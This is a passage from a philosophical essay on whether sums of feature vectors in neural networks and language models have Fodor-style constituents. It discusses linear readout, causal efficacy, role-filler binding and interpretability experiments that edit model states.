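(a + b) · a = 1 − 1/2 = 1/2,

which is above the threshold of 1/4. The test that found RED in the state for a small red square now finds a supposed RED-PLUS-SQUARE feature in the state for RED alone. It gives the same result for SQUARE alone and a higher reading, 1, when both are on. In every other case the reading is zero or negative. So this readout reliably detects whether the input is red or square but not large. Few people would say that the state for a plain red input has a constituent with that meaning.

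Elhage and colleagues express a similar intuition when they say that cat and car are features, whereas cat + car seems to be a mixture of features. Linear readout doesn't support this distinction, because it applies to features and mixtures in the same way. If only readouts along the network's real feature directions count, something else has to determine which directions those are, such as the sparsity conditions that can make a decomposition unique. Success at reading a direction then no longer shows that it is a real feature direction.

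The problem gets worse in larger networks. Vompa cites theorems showing that, in a space with many dimensions, a flat boundary can very probably separate any one of a set of random points from all the others, even if the number of points grows exponentially with the number of dimensions. A linear readout might therefore pick out the state for one sentence without detecting anything that the state shares with others. If a thousand states are linearly independent, then for any thousand values, even ones chosen by coin toss, there is a readout vector that yields those values.

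Researchers can guard against this by fitting a readout to some states and testing it on new ones, particularly new combinations of features. Success would show that the encoding treats a feature uniformly, but not that the feature was one of the vectors in the sum, since the detector for "red or square but not large" would pass the same test.

### Access depends on the permitted operations

To say exactly what readout adds to recoverability, we have to specify which operations a process may use. *Representational Acquisition Under Bounded Resources* (Wu, 2026) does this for a memory made of binary cells. A consumer, meaning a process that uses the memory, may look at only a limited number of cells before it answers. The information available to it about a fact is the most that any permitted way of looking would reveal. A memory can therefore hold a fact that is not available to a particular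 consumer.

In the simplest version of Wu's proof, two cells store the answer to a yes-or-no question. The first cell holds the result of a coin toss. The second holds the same value if the answer is no and the opposite value if it is yes. Each cell by itself is as random as a coin toss, so finding out anything about the answer requires reading both. With more coin tosses, the answer can require reading any number of cells. A reversible recoding of the same cells keeps all the information but puts the answer in a cell of its own, where it can be read in one look.

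Wu cautions against counting a neural network's forward pass as one look. A linear readout usually uses every unit, so by Wu's measure it can take as many looks as there are units. To apply the idea to sums of features, we can let the permitted operation be one weighted sum followed by one threshold. A feature is then available if a single such operation detects it correctly in every sum the network forms.

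Availability in this sense is stronger than recoverability. No weighted sum and threshold can determine whether Wu's two cells match, or whether a feature that adds 1 to a unit is present when others add 2 and 4. A more elaborate process could recover the answer in both cases.

But availability is weaker than Fodor and Pylyshyn's requirement that a complex symbol have its constituents as proper parts. If RED is (1, 0) and SQUARE is (0, 1), each has its own unit. Rotating both directions by 45 degrees makes RED about (0.71, 0.71) and SQUARE about (−0.71, 0.71). If we rotate the readout vectors too, every reading stays the same.

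After the rotation, though, whether RED is on can't be read from either unit alone. The first unit has activation 0 both for a red square and for a blank screen, and the second has activation 0.71 both for RED alone and for SQUARE alone. RED no longer has a place of its own. Since linear readout works equally well before and after the rotation, it can't establish that features are proper parts of a state.

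Readout fits better with Aydede's definition, which requires some aspect of the complex token to satisfy the criterion for each constituent. A machine must be able to test for the criterion reliably, and a weighted sum with a threshold is such a test when interference is low enough. Someone who accepts the definition still has to explain why RED's direction yields a constituent and the direction a + b does not.

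Wu proves a related result about systematic behaviour. Suppose a system can change any one of several independent facts without disturbing the rest, and can output any of them on request. If it never makes a mistake, it must have what van Gelder called functional compositionality, whatever its architecture. It has to keep each fact in a separate cell only if further assumptions hold, such as that there are exactly as many cells as facts and that changing one fact alters at most one cell.

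Even then, the result is only what Wu calls a fixed-slot code. Different slots may encode the same value in different ways, so the system might have no single symbol for John to use in more than one role. And overcomplete superposition does not satisfy the theorem's assumptions, because it has fewer units than features and turning on one feature typically changes many units. Wu's theorem therefore gives no reason to expect a network with readable features to keep each of them in its own location.

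Wu also judges what content a system has by the operations the system performs, not by what a hypothetical decoder could recover. By this standard, a researcher who trains a probe to find RED has shown that RED is available to a consumer that applies a certain weighted sum. The network may not include such a consumer. Whether it does depends on the weights leading out of the state and on what the rest of the network does with the result.

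## Whether the added vectors do causal work

In the simplest case, one layer of a network passes its state to the next through a table of weights W, and the effect of a sum is the sum of the effects:

W(a + b) = Wa + Wb.

According to Fodor and McLaughlin, a representation with no token present cannot cause anything. But if the network added RED's vector a to the state, this equation gives the exact amount RED contributed to each unit in the next layer. Suppose the triangular network feeds a unit with the weights (0.6, 1.04). RED and SQUARE each contribute 0.6 to the unit's input, so the total input for a small red square is 1.2. LARGE contributes −1.2, so the total input for a large red square is 0.

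But the equation holds for every way of dividing the state into summands. The state for a small red square is also −c, which contributes 1.2 by itself. We can use additivity to calculate what each summand contributes once we know what the summands are, but not to find out what they are.

### Where effects stop adding

Most networks also contain units that do more than pass on their input. A rectified unit with a threshold of 1 outputs the amount by which its input exceeds 1, or zero if it doesn't. If the unit in the example is of this kind, RED and SQUARE each produce no output alone, but together they produce 0.2.

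Removing either RED or SQUARE eliminates the entire output of 0.2, so if we measured contributions by removal, the two features would contribute a total of 0.4. We could give each feature half the credit, but that would be a convention rather than a fact about the unit. RED's contribution to the unit's input is 0.6 in every case. Additivity fails only when the unit turns its input into an output.

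Language models also rescale each state to a standard length before a layer uses it. Suppose RED is (1, 0), SQUARE is (0, 1) and the standard length is 1. RED alone stays as it is, while the state for a red square, (1, 1), shrinks to about (0.71, 0.71). If SQUARE has strength 3, the state (1, 3) shrinks to about (0.32, 0.95). RED has strength 1 in all three states before rescaling, but its strength afterwards is 1, about 0.71 and about 0.32. Within any one state the contributions still add up, because rescaling multiplies every summand by the same factor, but the size of RED's contribution depends on what else is active.

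### Whether the whole state leaves anything for its parts to do

Even where effects add, a critic could say that the added vectors cause nothing. Given the weights, the activations (0.5, 0.87) determine the input to every unit in the next layer, which seems to leave nothing for RED to cause. This is a version of the exclusion argument, which the philosopher Jaegwon Kim used against the idea that mental properties have effects beyond those of the brain states that realise them. Fodor and McLaughlin deny only that something absent can be a cause, whereas the exclusion argument also applies to components that are present.

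Classicists have a poor argument if they say that features do no causal work because the whole vector determines what the network does, since the same reasoning would apply to written words. The whole pattern of ink on a card determines what a scanner does, but we still say that the word "red" set the scanner off, because changing the other words would have made no difference. We can say the same about perpendicular features. If a unit's weights lie along RED, making SQUARE stronger or weaker leaves the unit's input unchanged. This defence is less convincing when the directions overlap, because changing SQUARE then does change the unit's input.

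Philosophers of physics have had a similar dispute about forces. Suppose one tug pulls a barge north, another pulls it east, and the barge accelerates north-east. In the early 1980s, Nancy Cartwright argued that only the resultant force is real in such cases, since the barge moves neither due north nor due east. She held that adding the components is a calculation, not a physical process. Lewis Creary replied that the components are real influences. On his view, some laws describe which influences are present, and others describe what happens when they combine.

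Even if Creary is right, it doesn't follow that every component is real, because we can resolve the force on the barge along any pair of axes. The northward and eastward pulls are special because a tug exerts each one. Features would need comparable sources. The layers of a language model add their outputs to a running total, so different parts of the network may have put RED and SQUARE into the state. But unlike the tugs, which are still pulling while their forces act on the barge, those parts have finished computing by the time a later layer uses the state. A single layer can also add many features at once, in which case there is no separate source for each.

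Smolensky preferred to compare the constituents to the notes of a chord, which share the same air but each have their own effects. In *Bee-ing There*, a dissertation on honeybee navigation, Tetzlaff (2006) argues that this comparison fails. Sound waves pass through one another unchanged and their displacements add, so a chord's component waves are present in the air. A network, however, can compute a tensor product without ever producing the vectors for its constituents. Tetzlaff agrees with Fodor and McLaughlin about a chord recorded on a single magnetic track. The patterns that the separate notes would have left are not on the tape, so they have no effects.

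The contrast is less clear for plain sums. Tetzlaff counts the waves as present because they add without disturbing one another, and feature vectors do the same wherever the network is linear. Waves also don't need separate sources, since a loudspeaker can produce a whole chord by moving one cone. If the notes are still in the air in that case, it is hard to see why the features are not in the state. The comparison fails at rectified units, which are more like a medium in which waves distort each other.

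Tetzlaff warns that connectionists may not want this result. If a sum of vectors tokens its summands, then presumably so does a sum of weight tables. One table of weights can turn the code for the pair (x, y) into the code for (y, x) in one step. This table is the sum of two others, one that moves the right-hand item to the left and one that moves the left-hand item to the right. If everything in these sums is tokened, the network seems to contain both the symbols and the steps of a Classical program, and so merely to implement it. That would undermine connectionism as a rival to classicism, but it is no reason to think the summands are absent.

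### Explanations that mention absent quantities

The philosopher Robert Matthews tried to show that vector constituents are causes by Fodor's own standards. On Tetzlaff's account of these standards, a science is committed to the existence of whatever its explanations must mention. It is committed to a property having effects if, under its laws, having the property is sufficient for some further event. Nobody can explain what Smolensky's networks do without mentioning the constituents, so Matthews concluded that the constituents exist and have effects. Tetzlaff replies that the explanations rely on mathematical relations among vectors and would work even if no constituent ever occurred.

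Smolensky's example of a restaurant calculator illustrates this. Suppose the bill is 110 including 10 per cent tax, and the customer wants to tip 20 per cent of the price of the food. The natural method is to work out that the food cost 100, then add a tip of 20 to the bill for a total of 130. The calculator instead uses the two percentages to work out the fraction 130/110 and multiplies the bill by it. We need the price of the food to explain why the answer is right, but the calculator never computes that price.

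Perpendicular features in a sum have a better claim to do causal work than the price of the food does. The state for a red square has a projection of 1 on RED, and a unit can respond to that projection. "The unit fires whenever the projection on RED exceeds 0.5" is the kind of law that Fodor's standard requires. However, this law is about projections, not about which vectors were added. In the triangular network, adding a and b gives the same vector as subtracting c, so a law about projections would apply equally to both.

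Projections also help defend a proposal by Terence Horgan and John Tienson. They concede that absent constituents have no effects, but argue that the fact that a vector has certain constituents can have effects, provided the vector carries that information. Tetzlaff objects that having a constituent, in Smolensky's sense, depends on a translation between vectors and trees, and the network contains no trees. A machine can respond to such a remote property only if some local physical property stands in for it, and he argues that nothing in the vector could do this except a tokened constituent. His objection may hold for tensor products, but a projection depends only on the units' present activations, so it is already a local physical property.

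### Causes that came earlier

Hadley suggests that the original vectors helped to produce the state, and a network can be designed to require this. Tetzlaff considers networks in which a complex vector can occur only if its constituents occurred earlier and helped to cause it. Causes of causes are usually causes too, so the constituents would also have helped to cause what the network did next, even though they were no longer present.

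Tetzlaff thinks this adds nothing to the explanation. If the same activations arose by a fluke, without the earlier vectors, the network would process them in exactly the same way, so the fact that those vectors occurred earlier can't explain the processing. He makes the same objection to van Gelder's argument that a network responds to a vector's location in the space of states, and that the vector's constituents determine that location. A vector with those activations would be in that location whatever its history.

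This seems right, and experimenters rely on it. They insert vectors that a network did not produce, and the later layers process them much as they would process the network's own. A state's history may still help to determine which decomposition of it is correct, without explaining what the summands do now. If the triangular network reached a state by adding a and b, that is a reason to describe the state as a + b and not as −c.

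### Chalmers's experiment with passive sentences

If structure can guide a process without tokened constituents, it should be possible to build a network in which it does. In *Connectionism and compositionality*, Chalmers (1993) trained a network to transform codes directly, without first recovering their constituents. He argued that recovering them would not make an interesting example, because a system that always unpacks its codes before using them in effect implements a Classical one.

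Chalmers formed 125 active sentences such as "John loves Michael", using five words for each position, and their 125 passive counterparts. He encoded them with a network of Pollack's kind, which had 39 input units, 13 hidden units and 39 output units. The input units formed three groups of 13, and each word had its own unit within a group. For passive sentences, the network first encoded phrases such as "is loved" and "by John", then took the resulting patterns as input. It learned to represent every sentence as a pattern over the 13 hidden units, from which it could recover the words.

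A second network, with 13 input, 13 hidden and 13 output units, then learned to turn the pattern for an active sentence into the pattern for its passive. Chalmers trained it on 75 randomly chosen pairs and tested it on the other 50 active sentences. All 50 outputs decoded to the correct passive. He also reports 100 per cent success from passive to active, but gives no count.

Chalmers points out that a network that had only memorised 75 pairs should have done no better than chance on the rest. The patterns must therefore have carried information about who loved whom in a form that the second network could use. If van Gelder is right that such patterns contain no tokens of the original words, the result is a counterexample to Fodor and McLaughlin's claim that only tokened constituents can guide a process.

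Chalmers's experiment was small. All the sentences had the same form, and the 75 training pairs almost certainly included every word in every position. Chalmers grants that people don't need to see more than half of the possible sentences before they can make passives, and he doesn't offer the network as a model of learning. We also can't tell from the success rate how the second network worked. Its hidden units could have separated the words while converting active to passive, which would be a kind of extraction.

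For sums of features, it matters more that the code was a learned compression. The hidden units receive a sum of vectors, one for each word in its position, but they then apply a nonlinear function to it, and the passive sentences go through this process more than once. The result need not contain a fixed vector for John. Chalmers regards this as an advantage because he thinks distributed codes can represent structure by varying the pattern for a concept with its position and neighbours. A feature direction, however, stays the same. His experiment is therefore evidence that a process can follow structure without tokened constituents, but not that fixed vectors in a sum have their own effects.

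### Changing one feature in a language model

Researchers can test for such effects by altering a trained model's state along chosen directions and observing the output. Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) did this with Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Haiku in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*. They trained a relative of the sparse autoencoder, with 30 million features, to imitate part of the model's processing, and used it to form hypotheses about which features affected which. They then tested these hypotheses in the original model by suppressing some features and adding others.

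When the prompt asks for the capital of the state containing Dallas, the model answers "Austin". Features for Texas are active while it computes this answer, although the prompt never mentions Texas. Lindsey and colleagues suppressed the Texas features and added California features from a similar prompt about Oakland, and the model answered "Sacramento". For some replacements that were not US states, they had to add the features more strongly.

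In a sample of 25 rhyming poems, researchers added a feature for "rabbit" or "green" before the second line, and the model ended the line with that word 70 per cent of the time. In one poem examined more closely, such a change affected the final word only when made at the line break, several words before that word appeared.

They also found a feature for adding a number that ends in 6 to one that ends in 9. It was active in simple sums and in a citation where the year of publication depended on adding the journal's volume number to a date around its founding. When they replaced it with the feature for adding two numbers that end in 9, the predicted year changed from 1995 to 1998. This is something like what Fodor and Pylyshyn wanted from a constituent, since the same item does the same job in different settings.

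Gurnee and colleagues (2026), in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, tested more recent Claude models on larger sets of questions. They calculated a direction for each entry in a model's vocabulary at each layer. This direction reflects how a small change in the state affects the model's tendency to produce that word, immediately or later, averaged over a thousand texts. To swap two concepts, they measured how much of each word's direction was in the state and exchanged the amounts. This left the part of the state perpendicular to both directions unchanged.

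When a model was prompted for the number of legs on the animal that spins webs, replacing the direction for "spider" with the one for "ant" changed the answer from 8 to 6. Across 50 questions with an unstated middle step, such swaps made the corresponding answer the most likely one 54 per cent of the time for Haiku 4.5, and 70 per cent for both Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.5. Swapping the animals took effect about 17 per cent earlier in the network than swapping the answers did, which suggests that the animal was a separate step, and not that the direction for "spider" simply includes some of the direction for "8".

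Gurnee and colleagues also tested the same swap with different questions. Replacing France with China changed the answers about the country's capital, language and continent to the right ones for China. In a wider test with countries, months, animals and numbers, the swap worked in 76 of 192 trials, and in 101 when they doubled its strength. It failed mostly where the original concept was only weakly present along its word's direction.

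Fodor and McLaughlin could reply that each of these experiments changes the whole state. This is true, but the state changes only along a few directions, and the effects match what those directions are supposed to mean. Either the features are tokened, and vector encodings can have constituents, or they are not, and it is hard to maintain that only tokened constituents make a systematic difference. One could insist that only the whole state is ever a cause, but this brings back the exclusion argument, which also counts against the words on a card being causes.

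### Features that a task does not use

A feature can be readable from a state without affecting what the network does. Gurnee and colleagues gave Sonnet 4.5 passages in Spanish and other languages without naming the language. "Spanish" was readable from the model's state whether the task was to name the language, answer a question that depended on it, continue the passage or detect a sentence in another language. They then replaced the direction for "Spanish" with the one for "French". The model now identified the passage as French, and when asked for a famous author in the passage's language, it changed its answer from García Márquez to Victor Hugo. But it still continued the passage in fluent Spanish and detected a French sentence in a Spanish passage.

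Across eight passages, the language was readable about equally often in all four tasks, but the swap reliably changed the answers in only two. The model must have used information about the language to continue the text, so it probably got that information from somewhere else. The swap altered the state only at the words of the question, so the information may have come from the words of the passage.

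Even for a single concept, the part of a vector that is easiest to decode with a probe need not be the part that most affects the model's answer. Gurnee and colleagues averaged a model's states over prompts that implied the same unstated concept to get a vector for that concept without using the word directions. They then split the vector into a combination of 25 word directions and a remainder. The combination accounted for only about 10 to 15 per cent of the vector's variance, but swapping it changed the answer as intended in 61 per cent of 90 prompts. Swapping the remainder worked in 28 per cent, and in only 6 per cent when the researchers held the relevant word directions fixed. A probe that used the whole vector could therefore be very accurate while mostly measuring the part that had little effect.

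### How an intervention can mislead

Changing a feature can also make it look more important than it is. To make the model produce synonyms instead of antonyms, Lindsey and colleagues had to add the synonym features at six times their usual strength, though the output began to change at about four times. In the rectified unit from earlier, RED contributes 0.6 at its usual strength, which is below the threshold, so the unit needs SQUARE as well. At six times that strength, RED contributes 3.6 and the unit fires without SQUARE. An experimenter who tried only the stronger setting would wrongly conclude that RED normally activates the unit by itself.

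Overlapping directions also make it hard to tell which feature caused an effect. In the triangular network, adding more of RED's vector lowers the readings for SQUARE and LARGE, so an apparent effect of more RED might be an effect of less LARGE. A direction also need not belong to a real feature to have effects. Pushing the state along a + b changes the next layer too, just as a readout along a + b gives a usable result. Interventions can rule out directions that make no difference, but they can't by themselves identify the vectors that the network added.

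Some agreement between hypothesis and experiment is also automatic. Lindsey and colleagues hold activations at their altered values up to a chosen layer, so direct effects before that layer must match the diagram they are testing. Effects in later layers can disagree with it, because the diagram may omit mechanisms or include steps that the original model does not take. They therefore put most weight on changes in the model's final output. They also say that their tracing method gave satisfying insight for only about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and that the cases they published are successes.

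Features can also have different effects in different contexts. When the model computes (4 + 5) × 3, the features for 4 + 5 make it more likely to output "9", but together with features that mark an unfinished calculation, they also help it reach 27. The effect of suppressing a feature in one context is therefore a poor guide to what the feature does in another.

### Computation without a feature for every step

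These experiments support the claim that some features have causal effects. A much stronger claim is that everything a network computes breaks down into features, each with its own direction and a meaning that we can understand in isolation. Finding many features that fit this description is only weak evidence that the whole computation does.

There is also a philosophical reason for doubt, which is that a network could follow a rule without having a feature for it. Daniel Dennett described a chess program that, according to the designer of a rival program, thought it should get its queen out early. This usefully described how the program played, but nothing in the program stated it. The tendency came from many other operations working together. And even if a network recognises Arabic by activating an ARABIC feature, something must activate that feature. That cannot always be another feature,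 so at some point the network must simply be disposed to respond in the right way.

Other quantities might have a direction, but we couldn't discover their meaning by looking at one feature at a time. For example, a program that repeats an operation ten times may keep count of the repetitions, and the count corresponds to nothing in its input or output. We could understand the count only by understanding the procedure that uses it.

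Gurnee and colleagues found a modest example of computation that does not use the kind of feature they were studying. When Sonnet 4.5 continued a text with lines of a fixed width, it broke the lines in roughly the right places, but the researchers could read no numbers along the word directions. Swapping the directions for numbers in the forties with those for numbers in the sixties did not move the breaks. When the researchers asked the model how long a line was, numbers became readable, and the same swap changed the answer from 46 to 65. The line-breaking process may still use some other direction for length, so this is not a proven case of computation without features.

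None of this would have troubled Fodor much. He accepted that the rules a mind follows may be built into it without being represented anywhere. He insisted only that the mind explicitly represent the thoughts it applies those rules to. A network's weights could serve as such rules while its states contained the thoughts. The strong claim about features could therefore be false even if some sums of features have constituents that do causal work.

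## Order, roles and binding in a sum

Suppose a state contains tokens of JOHN, LOVES and MARY, and all three have effects. The state may still fall short of a sentence, because vectors have the same sum in any order:

JOHN + LOVES + MARY = MARY + LOVES + JOHN.

A plain sum of feature vectors indicates which features are present but not how they are arranged, so a network with this state can't distinguish "John loves Mary" from "Mary loves John". Even if every summand is a token, addition alone doesn't produce a classical syntax, in which the arrangement of the constituents also matters.

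Wattenberg and Viégas (2024), in *Relational Composition in Neural Networks*, raise this problem for current research on feature vectors. The sum of DUCK and CAPYBARA represents a scene with both animals, but the sum is the same whether the duck is sitting on the capybara or the capybara on the duck. The sum also doesn't record which property belongs to which object, because a red square with a blue circle has the same four features as a blue square with a red circle.

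One could give every combination its own direction, such as JOHN-AS-AGENT and JOHN-AS-PATIENT. "John loves Mary" and "Mary loves John" would then have different sums. But if the directions are unrelated, a network could easily have one without the other, and so be able to represent the first sentence but not the second. This explains systematicity no better than storing sentences as a list of unanalysed items. A better explanation requires binding, a general way of combining a vector for John with a vector for the role of agent into a vector for the pair.

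### Multiplying fillers by roles

Smolensky's tensor products, which multiply each filler vector by its role vector and add the results, are one method of binding.

To keep the example small, leave out LOVES, which has the same role in both sentences. Let JOHN be (1, 0), MARY (0, 1), AGENT (1, 0) and PATIENT (0, 1). Each product consists of two copies of the filler, the first multiplied by the role's first number and the second by its second number:

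- JOHN as agent: (1 × JOHN, 0 × JOHN) = (1, 0, 0, 0)
- MARY as patient: (0 × MARY, 1 × MARY) = (0, 0, 0, 1)

Their sum is (1, 0, 0, 1). For "Mary loves John", the same procedure gives (0, 1, 1, 0), so the code preserves order. To find out who the agent is, one multiplies the first half of the state by AGENT's first number and the second half by its second number, and adds the results:

1 × (1, 0) + 0 × (0, 1) = (1, 0), which is JOHN.

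The state (1, 0, 0, 1) is JOHN followed by MARY, so concatenation is a special case of addition. If you stack two transparencies on a projector, one with "John" on the left and the other with "Mary" on the right, each word is as much a part of the display as if both were written on one sheet. That a network adds vectors therefore doesn't show that its states lack classical constituents. Whether they do depends largely on whether the vectors overlap.

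They do overlap if the roles are AGENT = (1, 1)/√2 and PATIENT = (1, −1)/√2. Since 1/√2 is about 0.71, the products are now

- JOHN as agent: (0.71, 0, 0.71, 0)
- MARY as patient: (0, 0.71, 0, −0.71)

and their sum is (0.71, 0.71, 0.71, −0.71). Neither half of this state is JOHN or MARY, and no other pair of units is either. The state for "Mary loves John" is (0.71, 0.71, −0.71, 0.71), which has the same first half. The first half thus shows who is involved, and the second half shows who does what to whom. Yet the same procedure still recovers both fillers exactly, apart from rounding:

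- agent: 0.71 × (0.71, 0.71) + 0.71 × (0.71, −0.71) = (1, 0)
- patient: 0.71 × (0.71, 0.71) − 0.71 × (0.71, −0.71) = (0, 1)

Zhang and McCoy (2026) explain in *A Unifying Perspective on Language Model Representations* that exact recovery is possible whenever the role vectors are linearly independent, even if they aren't perpendicular. One then multiplies by a different set of vectors, each chosen to respond to only one role, just as a suitable readout vector can respond to RED but not to WARM.

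### Whether rotating the roles destroys the constituents

Changing the roles in this way rotates the whole space of states. As with RED and SQUARE, rotating the next layer's weights to match leaves every weighted sum unchanged. Did the rotation destroy the constituents?

Stereo radio raises a similar question. An FM station transmits two signals, the sum of the left and right channels and the difference between them. It sends the sum so that older radios can play the broadcast. A stereo receiver adds the two signals to get the left channel and subtracts them to get the right. The receiver recovers both channels intact, even though the station sent neither as a separate signal.

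A classicist can say that the left channel is not a part of the broadcast and that JOHN is not a part of the rotated state. Two units hold the pattern for JOHN before the rotation, and no units hold it afterwards. New weights can compensate for the rotation, but on this view they don't make JOHN a part of the state, just as a decoder doesn't make the symbols it recovers parts of a Gödel numeral. Rotation can then destroy constituents without changing behaviour, so behaviour is poor evidence that a system has them.

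On the opposing view, only what processes can access matters. Theorists posited constituents to explain what minds can do, and that explanation uses the same fillers, roles and operations before and after the rotation. A difference in layout that affects no process can't help explain what the processes do. This fits Aydede's view that the arguments for a language of thought don't require tokened constituents. He also points out that Fodor and McLaughlin seem willing to grant tensor products constituent structure "in an extended sense".

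The appeal to access gives the better account of what constituents explain. But layout sometimes affects access, for instance when the units that hold the state are nonlinear. If they replace negative values with zero, (1, 0, 0, 1) is unchanged, but the rotated state becomes (0.71, 0.71, 0.71, 0). Reading out the agent from this state gives (1, 0.5), which is JOHN plus half of MARY.

Access also doesn't determine which roles are the real ones. Reading the filler of the role (1, 0) from the rotated state gives (0.71, 0.71), an equal mixture of JOHN and MARY. The state is therefore also a sum in which one mixture of the two people fills the role (1, 0) and another fills (0, 1). We can't tell from a single state which roles are real, but we might be able to from a large sample of states. The real roles would always give one of a small set of fillers, while the others would give a different mixture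 for each pair of people.

### Fillers are not summands

The summands are the bound pairs JOHN-as-agent and MARY-as-patient, not JOHN and MARY themselves. So a state that tokens its summands may still lack a token of JOHN, as with Jack in the 1990 argument.

A classicist wants the same JOHN to occur in both sentences, but the vectors for JOHN as agent and JOHN as patient may have nothing obvious in common. With the rotated roles, they are (0.71, 0, 0.71, 0) and (0.71, 0, −0.71, 0). Their dot product is zero, so they are no more alike than two unrelated features. The dot product is zero whenever the roles are perpendicular, including when the fillers lie side by side.

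Writing is similar in some ways. The word "John" on a card is always in a particular place, and a detector fixed on the left of the card would miss the word on the right. We count the inscriptions in both places as tokens of "John" because they have the same shape. In a tensor product, multiplying by a role vector is like moving the detector, and the result is the same for JOHN in either role. But one can cut the written word out of the card, whereas JOHN appears by itself only after the multiplication.

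The distinction also affects what researchers find. Wattenberg and Viégas consider a simple scheme representing the ordered pair (x, y) as Ax + By, where A and B are fixed tables of weights, one for each position. Tensor products also work this way, since binding a filler to a given role always applies the same table of weights to it. A feature with direction v then appears in the sums as Av or Bv. A sparse autoencoder would probably list these "echo features" separately, without indicating that they stand for the same concept. Its dictionary would contain the summands but not the fillers. Wattenberg and Viégas suggest looking for a single linear transformation that pairs up many such duplicates. Finding one would be strong evidence of binding.

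### Codes of a fixed size

Tensor products grow quickly. If each filler and role has 1,000 numbers, a bound pair has a million. Nested structures need even more. Encoding the phrase structure of "John loves Mary" means binding LOVES and MARY to their places in the predicate, adding the products, and then binding the sum to the role of predicate. This second binding produces a billion numbers.

Vector symbolic architectures avoid this growth by compressing each product to the size of the original vectors. In *Vector Symbolic Architectures Answer Jackendoff's Challenges for Cognitive Neuroscience*, Gayler describes a version that binds two vectors by multiplying them number by number, so two vectors of 1,000 numbers give another vector of 1,000. If every number is 1 or −1, multiplying by the same vector twice changes nothing, so AGENT * (AGENT * JOHN) = JOHN.

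The price is noise. Multiplying the state for "John loves Mary" by AGENT gives

JOHN + AGENT * ACTION * LOVES + AGENT * PATIENT * MARY.

The last two terms resemble no stored filler, but each is as long as JOHN, so together they outweigh it. To identify JOHN, the network has to compare the result with a separate list of known fillers. If the vectors are random and have 1,000 numbers each, the product averages about 1 with JOHN and about 0 with any other filler. The typical error is √(2/1,000), or about 0.04, so JOHN is easy to identify. With 100 bound pairs in the sum, the typical error rises to about 0.31, and in a list of thousands of fillers, a wrong one will probably match better than JOHN.

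These codes support Fodor and McLaughlin's objection in one respect. Gayler notes that adding vectors preserves similarity, whereas binding destroys it. A + B has a positive dot product with A, but the dot product of A * B with A is zero. JOHN is now a possible state of the same units, but the state for "John loves Mary" has roughly no projection on it. In a plain sum, that projection is the best candidate for a token of the feature, and it is missing here.

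They also support the other side in one respect, because a process can respond to the structure without first extracting JOHN. Multiplying AGENT * JOHN by JOHN * BILL gives AGENT * BILL. This single multiplication replaces JOHN with BILL in whatever role JOHN has, but it turns any other pairs in the sum into noise.

Adding the same vector twice still only doubles it. Binding properties to STAR doesn't fully solve this problem, because

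LITTLE * STAR + RED * STAR = (LITTLE + RED) * STAR,

which could mean a little star and a red star or one little red star. Gayler solves this by giving each object a label computed from its own properties. Two objects with identical properties still get identical vectors, which he considers reasonable. But a page can contain two tokens of exactly the same word, and it is part of the ordinary idea of a token that one can count them.

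### Tests on trained networks

In 2024 Wattenberg and Viégas reported mixed evidence that trained networks bind vectors by multiplication. A study of CLIP, a model that relates images to text, had largely negative results, but recurrent networks showed some signs of tensor products.

McCoy, Soulos and colleagues, including Smolensky, have since run much larger tests in *The Emergent Symbolic Structure of Artificial Neural Networks* (2026). They choose a set of fillers and roles for each input and train a second model to imitate the network's states. This model can only form tensor products, add them, and apply one linear transformation plus a constant. They then replace the network's states with the imitations and check whether the network still gives correct answers.

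One set of recurrent networks reversed lists of letters. With roles that gave each letter's position from both ends, the imitations worked in at least 99.98 per cent of test cases in all ten training runs. The imitations did poorly when every letter had the same role, which makes the code a plain sum. But the plain sum worked well for networks that sorted letters alphabetically. These networks seem to have learned a bag of features that leaves out the original order, which sorting doesn't require.

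McCoy and colleagues also tested GPT-OSS-20b, an open-weight language model from OpenAI, on six tasks in arithmetic, logic, coding and English grammar. At every layer, they replaced the model's states for the variable part of the input. With the best set of roles, average accuracy was never more than 2.36 percentage points below the model's own.

They then edited the model's real states. For a sentence about economists who stopped some polite tourists, they subtracted the vector for "polite" as a modifier of the object and added the vector for "polite" as a modifier of the subject. The model then responded as if the economists were polite. Across 31 kinds of edit, the average success rate was 90.3 per cent. Each edit can change every number in a state, so the method doesn't depend on any block of units holding the word, as one would expect with rotated roles rather than fillers laid side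 by side.

The networks might still have had a separate, unrelated vector for each pair. To test this, McCoy and colleagues withheld certain pairs from the imitation's training, such as the letter C in third place, and tested it on lists that contained them. If the vectors for pairs were unrelated, the imitation could do no better than put the leftover letters in the empty places at random. It generally did much better, for both the small networks and language models, except for one type of network trained to interleave letters.

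Zhang and McCoy found further evidence that different roles share the same fillers. Using sentences such as "the actor will see the chef", they built probes for the subject and the object from a single set of filler vectors, and these probes were about as accurate as probes trained separately for each role. For such simple sentences, the products of fillers and roles are few enough to fit in a language model's state. In a related experiment, their fillers had 128 numbers and their roles had 4, which makes 512 products, and the language models that McCoy and colleagues studied have states of 1,600 to 5,376 numbers.

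Zhang and McCoy's imitations accounted for over 90 per cent of the variance in models designed to produce sentence embeddings, but the guarantee for ordinary language models was only over 60 per cent, so a good deal of a state may be something else. The researchers also supply the roles, and a rich set of roles can mimic a simpler one, so a close match shows that some tensor product describes the states, not that the network uses those particular roles. McCoy and colleagues don't claim that the networks multiply fillers by roles. Their results therefore don't answer Fodor and McLaughlin's objection to tensor products, though they make it relevant to real language models.

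### A separate state for each word

The discussion so far has been about single states. A transformer, the type of network behind most language models, keeps a separate state at each layer for every word or piece of a word in its text. "John loves Mary" therefore has a row of states at each layer, in the same order as its words.

At the start of processing, the sequence of token vectors in GPT-OSS very closely resembles a classical sentence. The model doesn't add position vectors to its states, so "John" starts with the same vector wherever it occurs. Each occurrence has its own place in the sequence, so a sentence can use "loves" twice. The sequence even meets the requirement that constituents be proper parts of the whole.

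The ordered places that hold the input words give the classicist less support than they may seem to, because the designers provided the places and the text filled them. Words on a machine's input tape don't show that the representations it computes from them have constituents. Word order also isn't the same as role assignment, since "Mary is loved by John" puts the patient, Mary, first.

Later layers also mix the states. In GPT-OSS, imitations in which each state could encode only its own word did worse than the best ones, in which each state also encoded the words before it. When McCoy and colleagues changed which word filled a role, editing only the state at that word's position worked almost as well as editing all the affected states, but when they changed a word's role, editing only that position worked much less well. A word's identity thus stays fairly local, while the sentence's structure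 is spread over many positions. A single position can also carry a whole sentence. In all seven language models that McCoy and colleagues studied, a decoder trained on the state for the final full stop reconstructed simple subject-verb-object sentences perfectly.

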